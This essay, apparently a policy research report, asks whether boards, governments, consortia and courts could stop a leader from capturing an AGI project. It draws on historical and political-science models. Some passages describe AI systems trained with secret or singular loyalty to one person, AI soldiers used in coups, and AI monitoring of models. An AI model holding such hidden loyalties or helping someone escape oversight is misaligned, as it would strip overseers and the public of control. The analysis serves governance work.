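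This may be innocent, since companies know things that officials do not, and the accord they produced does call for outside audits. But it set no penalties or timetable. It also asks for independent oversight by company boards, although the man who wrote the first draft controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Six companies with conflicting interests signed the accord, whereas a dominant project would negotiate with fewer rivals present to object.

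The protection fails completely once a project gains a decisive advantage, but it would weaken well before then, when officials could no longer tell whether the project was obeying them. Trump has already said of outside inspection that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Forethought warns that secret loyalties, like the one Reeves builds in its scenario, could be very hard to detect, especially if the project is technologically far ahead of its overseers. Inspectors who had to use the project's own AI to examine it would not be independent of the project.

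A government needs no technical understanding to cut off electricity to the data centres on its territory, which use enormous amounts of it. The project's leader could prevent this only by deterring the government or resisting it by force. Forethought describes how that might happen, for example by hacking a military's autonomous weapons.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, Gevurtz's example of a company answerable only to its shareholders, shows how long a state can take to control a company it has come to depend on. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly of English trade with the East in 1600. The company's troops won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. Two years later Parliament made the company pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave the government a financial stake in the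 conquest.

By 1772 famine in Bengal, military spending and excessive dividends had brought the company close to bankruptcy, and it asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which limited dividends and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and war in India. The Act also created a governor-general with a council of four, and a Supreme Court in Calcutta. In the spring of 1773 the House of Commons, where many members held company stock, examined Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey and a fellow member. The House resolved that he had taken £234,000 in Bengal, and then that he had rendered "great and meritorious services to his country".

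The Act worked badly, because the governor-general had one vote in five and his council fought him for years. In 1783 the Commons passed a bill to hand the company to commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Lords rejected it after George III let peers know that he would regard its supporters as enemies. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 passed because it took less power from the company. It let ministers overrule the directors on war and government through a new Board of Control, but left the directors their trade and the right to appoint officials.

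Formally, ministers were now in charge. Yet the company's army kept growing, to between 200,000 and 260,000 men by 1803. Richard Wellesley, then governor-general, conquered much of India against the directors' wishes before they recalled him in 1805. A letter to London and its reply could take a year, so he could present his superiors with wars he had already won. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commerce in 1833. The Crown took over the company's government of India in November 1858, after the soldiers' revolt.

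The state did win in the end, and the company's army never threatened London. But 85 years passed between the first of these Acts and the last. Parliament made its boldest moves when the company was weak, after it ran out of money and after its army mutinied, and was slow to act on the harm the company did at other times. From 1793 the charter came up for renewal every twenty years, which gave ministers a fixed date on which to demand more. They have no such date with an AI company, but a licence that expires would give them one.

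The people of India had no vote under the East India Company, and they still had none when the British Crown took over. Foreigners affected by an AGI project would be in much the same position if the project's home government took it over.

The comparison is weak in several ways, some suggesting that an AGI project would be easier to control than the company was, and others that it would be harder. The company's power lay months away by sea, although its directors, its warehouses and most of its shareholders were within Parliament's reach. An AGI project would operate largely at home, where officials could easily visit it. But its systems might run in every department of the government that regulates it, whereas the company's soldiers did not work inside British ministries. The company also never had a decisive advantage over the British state, so its history is good evidence about dependence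 and influence but almost no evidence about what happens when a government can no longer compel a company at all.

### When the government runs the project

If regulation is too weak, a government might run the project itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This would remove the private owner, but the officials who could have fined the company or revoked its licence would now be responsible for the project's success.

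Bermeo's account of backsliding applies to such a project almost unchanged. The project's head would be an elected leader with a mandate, and its overseers would be ordinary state bodies that this leader could fill with loyalists. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, are one example. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in a single night. Eight months later a federal judge found that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

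Voters would regain some influence, since they could remove the president who controlled the project. But if the work was secret, they could hardly judge how the president was running it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would have to be fast and secret, and so would leave out the public. It adds that a system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would give those who control it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive.

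Their argument starts from an assumption made by those who favour a race, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. They show that racing is dangerous if this is true. If the advantage turned out to be smaller, or rivals caught up quickly, the project would concentrate less power. But a government that did not believe in the advantage would have little reason to build such a project.

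Secrecy kept most of Congress from overseeing the original Manhattan Project. Congress provided about $2 billion for it, though most members did not know what the money was for. In June 1943 Truman, then a senator who led a committee investigating waste in war spending, asked about a large plant in Washington State. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave it alone, and Truman, though a diligent overseer, had a good reason to agree. He received a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created its own committee to oversee it in 1946, after the United States had already used the bomb twice.

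Some of this secrecy already exists in the US government's dealings with private developers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that Congress needed full access to it while writing its own rules.

Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless other dangers make it necessary, and to "coup-proof" any they build. It recommends AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, and a limit on how many military systems one person may direct. It also recommends technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. That would have helped in 1943, when the senators had nobody of their own who could examine the plant and keep the secret.

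A government-run project also removes a step. A private project's leader who wants political power must first escape the company's overseers and then overcome the state, which may have noticed by then. A president who captures a national project already controls the state. Public ownership therefore makes capture harder for the project's director and easier for the head of government.

### Partners, and the lesson of Article 7

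A consortium of countries would add overseers whom no single president appoints. The members of the European Union are in a similar position, since each can object to what another does but cannot give it orders. Their attempt to discipline Hungary is a closer precedent for a consortium than anything that happened inside Hungary.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets member states act against a government that violates the Union's basic values, which include democracy and the rule of law. The Council, where ministers from the member states meet, can declare a "clear risk" of a serious breach by a four-fifths majority. It can suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, only after the heads of government of all the other member states agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The suspension itself needs only a qualified majority.

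The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. The procedure's drafters had assumed that only one member at a time would violate EU values, but each government promised to veto sanctions against the other, and a single veto blocks them. When Polish voters replaced their government in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, offered Hungary the same protection. While Orbán was in office, ministers questioned Hungary at several hearings but never voted on whether there was a risk of a serious violation.

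Withholding money achieved more, largely because it did not require unanimity. A regulation in force since 2021 lets the Council suspend payments by qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. In December 2022 the Council froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds, and the Commission held back further billions under other rules. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority, and in 2023 it passed a law that strengthened the judges' own governing council.

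That December the Commission made about €10.2 billion available again, on the eve of a summit where Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. Many members of the European Parliament believed the Commission had released the money in exchange for his cooperation. The Commission denied this, and Parliament took the Commission to court. The conditions therefore produced specific reforms without weakening Orbán's hold on the country, and Hungary's veto on other questions gave it bargaining power over the money.

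The lesson for a consortium is to require less than unanimity to suspend a member, and to attach automatic penalties to specific breaches. The precedent doesn't fit in one important respect, because the EU was watching what a member did with its own institutions, while a consortium would have to worry about what a member, particularly the country that hosts the data centres, might do with the shared project.

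### An Intelsat for AGI

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI would mainly have commercial uses. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. The United States led the organisation and paid most of the cost, but accepted limits on its control to gain partners.

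The voting rules set those limits. Under the interim agreement of 1964, members voted in proportion to their investment, which gave the United States 61 per cent, Western Europe 30.5 and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5. A major decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 points from other members. The Americans could block any major decision, but they needed some European support to pass one, because the other three countries had too few votes.

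The agreement also required the members to renegotiate it within a few years. The permanent rules, in force from 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. Major decisions needed either four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. The table compares these rules with Article 7.

| Rule | Votes needed | What the accused or largest member needs to block a decision |
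|---|---|---|
| Article 7, finding of a serious breach | Every other member state | One ally |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The largest member's share plus 12.5 points | No allies |
| Intelsat, 1973 | Two-thirds of votes and four governors, or all governors but three | Three allies |

The 1973 rule would suit an AGI consortium better than either of the others. A dominant member could not act alone and, even with one or two allies, could not block the rest on a decision such as reopening the project to auditors. Intelsat also separated the operator from the largest voter. At first Comsat, an American company, both managed the satellites and cast the American votes, much like a chief executive who also chairs the board. The permanent agreement gradually replaced Comsat as manager with a director general who answered to all the members.

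It is less clear that a country leading in AGI would accept such terms. The United States needed partners in the 1960s because international telephone calls also had to be connected in the other country. An American AGI project needs foreign partners too, for Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips, but it could buy these without offering anyone a vote. Its need would also shrink once the data centres were running, so the allies would have to bargain early.

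A second objection is that partners in a merged project would gain a vote but lose the check that rival projects provide. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought considered whether Western AGI projects should merge. They found the effect on a race with China unclear. The effect on security was also unclear, because a single project is easier to defend but is a more attractive target. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and leaned against it for that reason. Competing companies can hire one another's dissatisfied staff, serve one another's customers and expose one another's faults, and a consortium's voting rules would have to make up for the loss of these checks.

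Votes also protect the partners only if the project's managers obey the results. A host government could send soldiers to the data centres, or the director could train a secret loyalty into the next model, without a vote. The partners would be safer if they also divided physical control, for instance by putting computing centres in several countries and requiring keys from several members to run the strongest model. But each country could then stop the project, and a backsliding member could use that power as Orbán used his veto.

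## Do a few decisive people make capture easier or harder?

Eight million Hungarians could vote on whether to keep Orbán, while four directors were enough to dismiss Altman at OpenAI. A president who wants to escape control has to manage voters, protesters, a party, and thousands of judges, officials, police officers and journalists. The leader of an AGI project has to manage a board, perhaps some trustees or co-founders, and the senior engineers who understand the systems well enough to notice tampering or to run them for somebody else.

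Having only a few decisive people could make capture easier, because the leader has fewer people to win over, or harder, because the leader can less easily do without any one of them. Political scientists who study dictatorships have modelled rulers in this position, and in some ways their models fit an AGI project better than Bermeo's account of elected leaders does.

### What loyalty costs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed selectorate theory to explain why some bad rulers last so long. It describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. W is about half of S in a democracy and a tiny fraction of it in a personal dictatorship.

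A leader with a small winning coalition can pay supporters privately, but one with a large coalition cannot bribe everyone in it and so has to offer policies that benefit the public. *Policy failure and political survival* explains that a large selectorate also makes supporters loyal, because they fear that the next leader will choose other people for the coalition.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives a short algebraic version of the argument. Suppose a leader has revenue R to distribute and needs the support of W people out of S eligible ones. A challenger can promise each member of a new coalition at most R/W. But once in power, the challenger may replace some of them with people he likes better, so a defector expects to keep a place only with probability W/S. The promise is therefore worth R/W × W/S = R/S. A leader who pays each supporter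 R/S is safe and keeps the rest.

Suppose a project's leader has 100 units of money and status to hand out and needs the support of 30 directors and engineers. If only 40 people in the world could fill those positions, the leader has to give each supporter 2.5 units, 75 in total, and keeps 25. If 3,000 people could fill them, the leader gives out one unit in total and keeps 99. A leader can keep most of the money and status by relying on a small coalition only when its members are easy to replace, and the best AI researchers are hard to replace.

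How much it takes to win over the decisive people also depends on whether a challenger can guarantee them a place. In 2023, Microsoft removed that doubt for OpenAI's staff by offering them jobs.

The theory implies that a leader can satisfy even demanding supporters without protecting people outside the project, because those supporters want shares, promotions and access to the best models. The theory also takes W and S as given, whereas a leader trying to capture a project will try to change them.

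### Dictators who outgrow their allies

Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes (2009)* describes how a ruler who depends on allies can stop depending on them. With some help from his later work with Carles Boix, the argument runs as follows:

1. The ruler is too weak to govern alone, so he promises a group of allies a share of power.
2. No court or other outside authority can make him keep the promise.
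3. He governs largely in secret. The allies see only imperfectly whether he is taking more than his share.
4. Their only punishment is to overthrow him, which is dangerous and may fail, so they tolerate small grabs.
5. Each successful grab makes him stronger and a rebellion less likely to succeed. Past a certain point the threat of rebellion is no longer credible.

Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still threaten the ruler and "established" once they cannot.

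Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model when an ally would join a rebellion. A loyal ally receives a benefit b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who rebels receives θ from the challenger whether or not the rebellion succeeds, but suffers a punishment r if it fails. An ally is therefore better off rebelling only when the chance of failure is below θ/(b + r). If b is 1, θ is 2 and r is 3, allies will rebel when the chance of failure is under a half. If the punishment rises to 7, the chance must be under a quarter.

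Boix and Svolik's evidence comes from dictatorships with legislatures, which let allies check on the ruler at regular meetings. Their model predicts that such bodies collapse when power shifts towards the ruler. They used two indirect measures of such shifts, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War, and both affected the survival of legislatures in the expected direction. They also found that rulers who shared power through institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. Using Svolik's data, Gehlbach and colleagues report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. This evidence supports the idea that allies restrain a ruler only while they can threaten him, but it does not directly trace the small power grabs, which the ruler takes care to hide.

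A company resembles Svolik's dictatorship more than Bermeo's democracy in who can check the leader. Orbán could appoint judges, but he could not replace Hungary's voters. In a company, the people who can check the leader work with the leader every day, rely on the leader for information, and may owe the leader their positions. A grab for power can therefore weaken the people who would have to punish it. They may also have no punishment milder than dismissal.

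The fit is imperfect. An outside court will enforce a valid board vote, and a director who fails loses a seat and some reputation, not their life or liberty. The punishment r is therefore much smaller, so directors should be more willing to act than a dictator's generals. But a director also gains less from success than a general who hopes to share in the spoils.

The two templates may describe the same process. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that scholars should study the gradual concentration of authority in individual leaders in all kinds of regimes, without first sorting countries into democracies and personal dictatorships.

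A failed attempt to remove a leader may speed up the concentration of power. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue that a dictator's personal power can grow in sudden surges, and they study the period after a failed coup, when the plotters have exposed themselves. Similarly, a chief executive who survives a dismissal learns who voted for it.

### Seven directors

Suppose a project's leader has done something that warrants removal, and removing them takes the votes of four of the seven directors. If each director judges independently and has a 0.7 probability of voting for removal, the chance that at least four do is 87 per cent.

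If two directors retire and the leader replaces them with loyalists who will never vote for removal, four of the remaining five must agree, and the chance of removal falls to 53 per cent. With three loyalists, all four of the others must agree, and the chance falls to 24 per cent. With four, removal is impossible. The first replacement lowers the chance by 13 percentage points, the second by 21 and the third by 29, so each does more damage than the one before, even though they look alike from outside.

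A legislature is much harder to change in this way. If removing the leader took 51 votes out of 101 and each member had the same 0.7 probability of voting for it, removal would be almost certain. The leader would have to replace 28 or 29 members to cut the chance of removal to about even. That is about the same proportion as two directors out of seven, but two directors can retire in an ordinary year, whereas replacing 29 legislators would cause a scandal.

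Real directors read the same reports and talk to one another, so they tend to be right or wrong together rather than independently. Suppose the evidence is clear half the time, when each director has a 0.95 probability of acting, and unclear the other half, when the probability is 0.45. Each director's average probability of acting is still 0.7.

Directors may also hesitate because they fear losing the vote. Suppose each has a 0.7 probability of finding the evidence convincing, but a convinced director votes for removal only if it is more likely than not to succeed, as in the example with a punishment of 3. On a board without loyalists, a convinced director needs three of the other six to be convinced too, and the chance of that is 93 per cent. With two loyalists the chance falls to 65 per cent, and with three it is only 34 per cent, so no director votes for removal.

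| Loyalists on the board | Independent directors | Directors who share evidence | Directors who fear losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 70% | 87% |
| 1 | 74% | 63% | 74% |
| 2 | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| 3 | 24% | 43% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When directors all rely on the same evidence, an honest board is less reliable, because one misleading report can fool everyone. But a partly packed board is more dangerous to the leader, because clear evidence convinces all the remaining directors at once. A leader who controls what directors read therefore gains more than these figures suggest. Fear produces the sudden change that Svolik describes. If the punishment were harsher and directors wanted a 75 per cent chance of success before acting, they would stop acting once the leader had appointed a second loyalist. The leader can become safe either by appointing friends or by punishing a critic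 to deter the others.

At Anthropic, the founders' votes choose three of the seven directors. If those three would never act against a founder, dismissing the chief executive would take all four of the others, which is the 24 per cent case. But the 0.7 probability behind that figure is invented, and the founders' directors might well act.

Directors also have to consider what happens after they win. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which some members of a ruling group can expel the others if they have more combined power. If three people have power 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so no one is expelled. If a fourth person with power 10 joins, the other three expel that person, because they know they will be safe with one another afterwards. If a fifth with power 20 joins as well,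 no one is expelled, because the member with 10 knows who would be next. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the members with 10 and 20 to Lavrentiy Beria and Stalin. The Soviet leaders tolerated Stalin until he died, then eliminated Beria within months.

The same fear could protect a project's leader, because a head of research who helps remove the chief executive may be the next person the board finds too powerful. The political scientist Kaire makes a similar point about dictatorships, where members of the elite may each have real power but be unable to agree on when or how to challenge the ruler.

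### What happens on company boards

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) tests whether chief executives are safer among directors who joined after them. It calls such directors "co-opted", on the theory that they feel loyal to the chief executive who helped choose them. In its sample of American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010, an average of 69 per cent of directors were independent in the usual sense, meaning they were not employees and had no close ties to the company, but 47 per cent were co-opted. The share of co-opted directors rose steadily during a chief executive's tenure while the share of independent ones hardly changed, so a board could look equally independent each year as it filled with the chief executive's appointees.

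Boards usually become more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the share price does badly. This link weakened by almost two-thirds when the co-opted share of the board rose by one standard deviation, from 47 to about 79 per cent, and nearly vanished when every director was co-opted. The same one-standard-deviation rise was associated with about 7 per cent more pay for the chief executive, roughly $345,000 a year, but not with more of their wealth being tied to the share price. The standard measure of board independence explained little of this. The directors who seemed to restrain chief executives were independent ones appointed before the chief executive took office.

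Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which is an imperfect measure. When returns were average, chief executives with more co-opted boards left before 60 more often, perhaps because some of these departures were voluntary. The researchers therefore found that co-option weakens the link between failure and dismissal, not that it makes a chief executive's job safer in general.

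Causation is also uncertain, because a successful chief executive may both stay longer and attract sympathetic directors. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and allowed for the chief executive's tenure. They then used a 2002 rule change, in which the two main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen boards made them more co-opted. In this test, the effect on pay held up well. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction as before but only weakly significant, and the effect on investment was not significant.

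Later studies mostly confirm the pattern but disagree about whether it is bad. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* cites a 2019 study finding that co-opted directors make dismissal less likely. In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) report that such boards adopt more defences against takeovers, which would also block outsiders, and that good governance in other respects reduces the effect. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that companies with co-opted boards innovate more, apparently because their managers worry less about being fired when an experiment fails. The leader of an AGI project could honestly cite this as a reason to appoint friendly directors.

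These studies test whether boards dismiss chief executives who lose money. A dominant project would be making a great deal of money, and no one has tested whether co-opted directors are slower to act against a leader who ignores a safety committee. Appointment date is also only a proxy for a chief executive's influence over a director. In a company that its founder still runs, every director who joined later counts as co-opted, even one chosen by an independent trust. Still, many directors in these studies seem to have been lenient toward the person who brought them in, even though they had less at stake than they would in an AGI project and faced a fairly simple question.

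### When small numbers help overseers

Four directors can reach a decision in one telephone call, whereas people who dislike a country's regime may not know how many others agree with them. An ambitious minority can exploit that uncertainty. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the argument of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A plotter may therefore assemble the senior commanders and announce that everyone has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. This bluff should be much harder to use on seven directors who know one another, because they can find out privately where they stand.

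Small groups are also less predictable, which can put even a leader whom most members prefer to keep at risk of removal. If each of 101 legislators independently had a 0.4 probability of voting for removal, a majority would do so about 2 per cent of the time. On a board of seven, the figure would be 29 per cent.

One person can expose a plan, and a senior engineer at a project may know enough to be believed. A leader who needs fewer accomplices runs less risk of exposure. If each accomplice had an independent 2 per cent chance of talking, a plan involving 100 people would have an 87 per cent chance of leaking, and a plan involving ten only 18 per cent. But a government usually survives the resignation of one official, whereas a project might lose months if the two people who understand its training system walked out.

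V-Dem researchers argue that dictatorships resting on very small coalitions may look stable but often collapse when a key group of insiders withdraws its support, while a broader coalition can survive the loss of one faction. Similarly, the leader of a project with few indispensable people is strong until one group of them leaves. But the first director to suggest dismissing the leader takes a risk that the others do not, so each may wait for somebody else to act.

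A small number of decisive people probably makes capture easier when the leader influences who they are, and harder when somebody else appoints them and they are hard to replace. Fixed terms, and a rule that the chief executive has no part in nominating directors, would matter more on a board of seven than in a parliament. Regular meetings matter too. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, which Gehlbach and colleagues present, a ruler with two supporters can cheat one and keep the other if the two never talk to each other. If they sit on the same council, both will abandon him when he cheats one. A chief executive who briefs directors one at a time avoids that risk.

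### When the leader no longer needs people

All these models assume that a ruler needs help. Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove this need. Its researchers use "singular loyalty" to describe AI systems built to openly obey one person or a small group, in contrast to secret loyalty. A leader has to persuade and pay human allies, who may still change their minds, but would not face these problems with a singularly loyal AI workforce. The leader could eventually use that workforce to replace even the supporters who helped build it.

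Davidson says in the same interview that leaders who dismantle checks today have to invent justifications their helpers can believe, because many helpers have ethical standards. His example is Ghana, where a military government lost so much support across society that it handed power back. He thinks sufficiently capable AI soldiers could replace the people who refused to cooperate, and not all of the systems would need to be loyal. If a tenth of a military's systems obeyed the plotter and the rest were trained to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the tenth might be enough. A rule that AI must stay out of politics would then help whoever moved first.

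Selectorate theory suggests that a leader would benefit from AI well before it could do everything. If AI tools let a merely good engineer do the work of an exceptional one, the pool of possible replacements grows. In the earlier example, if the leader still needed 30 people, widening the pool from 40 to 300 would cut the cost of loyalty from 75 units to 10. The engineers' formal rights would not change, but their threat to resign would be worth much less.

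AI agents already do part of the research at leading companies, including some of the work that gives staff their bargaining power, but a leader may still need the staff who remain. If a project needs ten kinds of work and AI does nine of them, the people who do the tenth can still stop it, and may have more bargaining power than before because there are fewer of them. The share of tasks that AI completes is therefore a poor measure of a leader's independence. It would be more useful to know how many people could stop the next training run by refusing to work on it, and whether anyone other than the leader could order the AI systems to stop.

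Whether automation favours the leader depends on whose orders the AI systems follow. OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023 because the staff could leave with him. If AI systems had been doing the staff's work and had obeyed whoever was chief executive, they would have worked for his successor the next morning, and the dismissal would probably have stood. If they had obeyed Altman personally, even a unanimous board could not have removed him in practice. The engineers who write the rules on whose orders the systems follow would then matter more than the directors, and the leader would still need those engineers for a while.

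## What happens to checks when capabilities grow quickly?

Engineers can restrain a project's leader only until AI can do their work, and other overseers can do so only if they respond in time. Rapid progress in AI could give both groups less time to act.

Citizens of backsliding states usually have years to respond, although most of the declining democracies in V-Dem's data broke down anyway. Hungary's leaders governed for sixteen years from 2010, but they had rewritten the constitution and the election rules by the end of 2011, and voters had no chance to respond until 2014. Voters still removed Orbán in the end, because a slow check can work if the leader cannot or does not get rid of it. A company's leader faces no scheduled vote of that kind, so its overseers would have to act before the leader had finished taking control.

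### Is there time to respond?

A check works only if overseers can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the check stops constraining the leader. Suppose the leader needs *n* steps to capture the project and takes one every *s* weeks. If overseers recognise the pattern after step *k*, they have (*n* − *k*) × *s* weeks left to decide and act.

Suppose capture takes eight steps and the pattern becomes clear after the fourth. If each step takes six months, the last four take 24 months. In that time a legislature could pass a law, many court cases could finish, and a country that votes every four years would have an even chance of holding an election. If each step takes three weeks, the last four take 12 weeks. A board that meets quarterly can go 13 weeks between meetings, so if the fourth step came just after a meeting, the leader could finish a week before the board met again.

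If the overseers noticed after the second step, they would have 36 months to act at the slower pace and 18 weeks at the faster one. The earlier warning gains them a year at the slower pace and six weeks at the faster one. In 18 weeks the board would hold at least one regular meeting. But if it needed one meeting to order an inquiry and another to vote, it would be in time only if the first fell within five weeks.

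The table compares the two original windows with how long some responses take.

| Response | Time needed | If 24 months remain | If 12 weeks remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election held every four years | Up to 48 months | Even chance that one falls in time | About 1 chance in 17 |
| *Musk v. OpenAI*, first suit to verdict | About 26 months | Too late | Too late |
| Two quarterly board meetings | 13 to 26 weeks | In time | Too late |
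| *Schnell*, suit to final ruling | 4 weeks | In time | In time |
| Emergency board vote | Days | In time | In time |

How quickly a check works therefore depends a great deal on what is in dispute. The *Schnell* judges had to rule on the date of one meeting, whereas Musk was contesting years of decisions about a charity's purpose. A dispute over the capture of an AGI project would be more like Musk's.

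A check can also stop working before the last step. If a leader's third loyal director joined a seven-member board at step six, the board would have only two steps left in which it could realistically dismiss the leader, or six weeks at the faster pace.

Directors can act between quarterly meetings, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, but an emergency vote is quick only once they agree that there is an emergency.

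### How fast is AI research moving?

The pace of AI research indirectly indicates how fast a leader could take these steps. Each new generation of models raises questions a leader could exploit, such as who may use the model, whose orders it follows and which staff it replaces.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated how often agents finished research tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per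 cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. In interviews, they complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

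The Rundown AI reports that METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

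In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested that the speed-up came from training models to reason at length, rather than from AI agents helping with research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way and agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because this training reached full scale there later. If so, the speed-up was a one-time gain and is little evidence of what better agents will do next.

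METR saw internal evidence and nostalgebraist did not, but the timing fits both explanations. Either way, Anthropic seems to be improving about twice as fast as before. If a leader's steps sped up by the same factor, the 24 months in the example would shrink to about 13.

Some forecasts imply much faster change. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with companies' reports on their own work, using the longest tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks predicted tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, predicted tasks more than 100 times longer than either. Naam says the gap is still growing.

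His comparison is a good reason not to use benchmark scores to estimate how soon a leader could do without staff. It is weaker as evidence that little is changing, because the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled in seven months.

### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

People who expect a far larger speed-up usually have a feedback loop in mind. AI systems find better algorithms, which make AI cheaper to run and more capable, so the company can use more and better AI systems to research the next improvement. This could happen without any new chips.

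Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in three-quarters of the time, so the next two take 9 months and about 7. If each takes 2.5 times as much research, the next two take 15 months and about 19, and progress slows down. The disagreement is partly about whether the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers.

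Another question is whether more researchers would help. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers with AI tools can write code and prepare experiments in hours, but still need computing time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works, so the wait for machines limits progress. OpenAI accepts in its September report that computing power limits progress and may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

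OpenAI's figures give this view some support. In August its researchers ran a record number of experiments each, although the company's computing power had also grown since 2025. The anonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read the November charts as showing that researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power would produce that pattern, but this is one reader's interpretation of a few months of data.

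Another objection is that some algorithms help a lot only in very large training runs. If the company could not buy more chips, it would gain less from such algorithms than past progress suggests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. He thinks the problem is real but small, because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale. This is a guess about how companies work, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

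Even if the sceptics are right about the feedback loop, faster work still makes oversight harder. A project that works twice as fast halves the time between its important decisions, and courts, legislatures and boards do not speed up with it.

### What slows a leader down

Speed also has disadvantages for the leader. A backsliding president benefits from the gaps between steps, because people get used to one change before the next arrives. Eight steps at six-month intervals take about four years, during which directors retire and reporters move to other stories. At three-week intervals they take about half a year, and the same people would see every step.

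Building support also takes time. Orbán's allies spent eight years gathering the outlets they gave to a single media foundation. A chief executive may have to wait for a director's term to end, then find a successor who is both loyal and acceptable to the rest of the board. Any such step that the leader cannot skip limits how fast the whole sequence can go. Capable AI could make some of these steps unnecessary, for instance by replacing a head of research whom the leader would otherwise have to win over.

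Overseers can also lengthen the gaps. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. A 60-day notice period, for example, would give officials 60 days however fast the research was moving. But a leader could announce eight changes on one day and make them all 60 days later, unless the rules required each change to take effect before the leader announced the next.

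Overseers can also use AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, roughly a word or part of one, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. With similar tools, an auditor could review every change to a model's access permissions within hours instead of waiting for a quarterly report.

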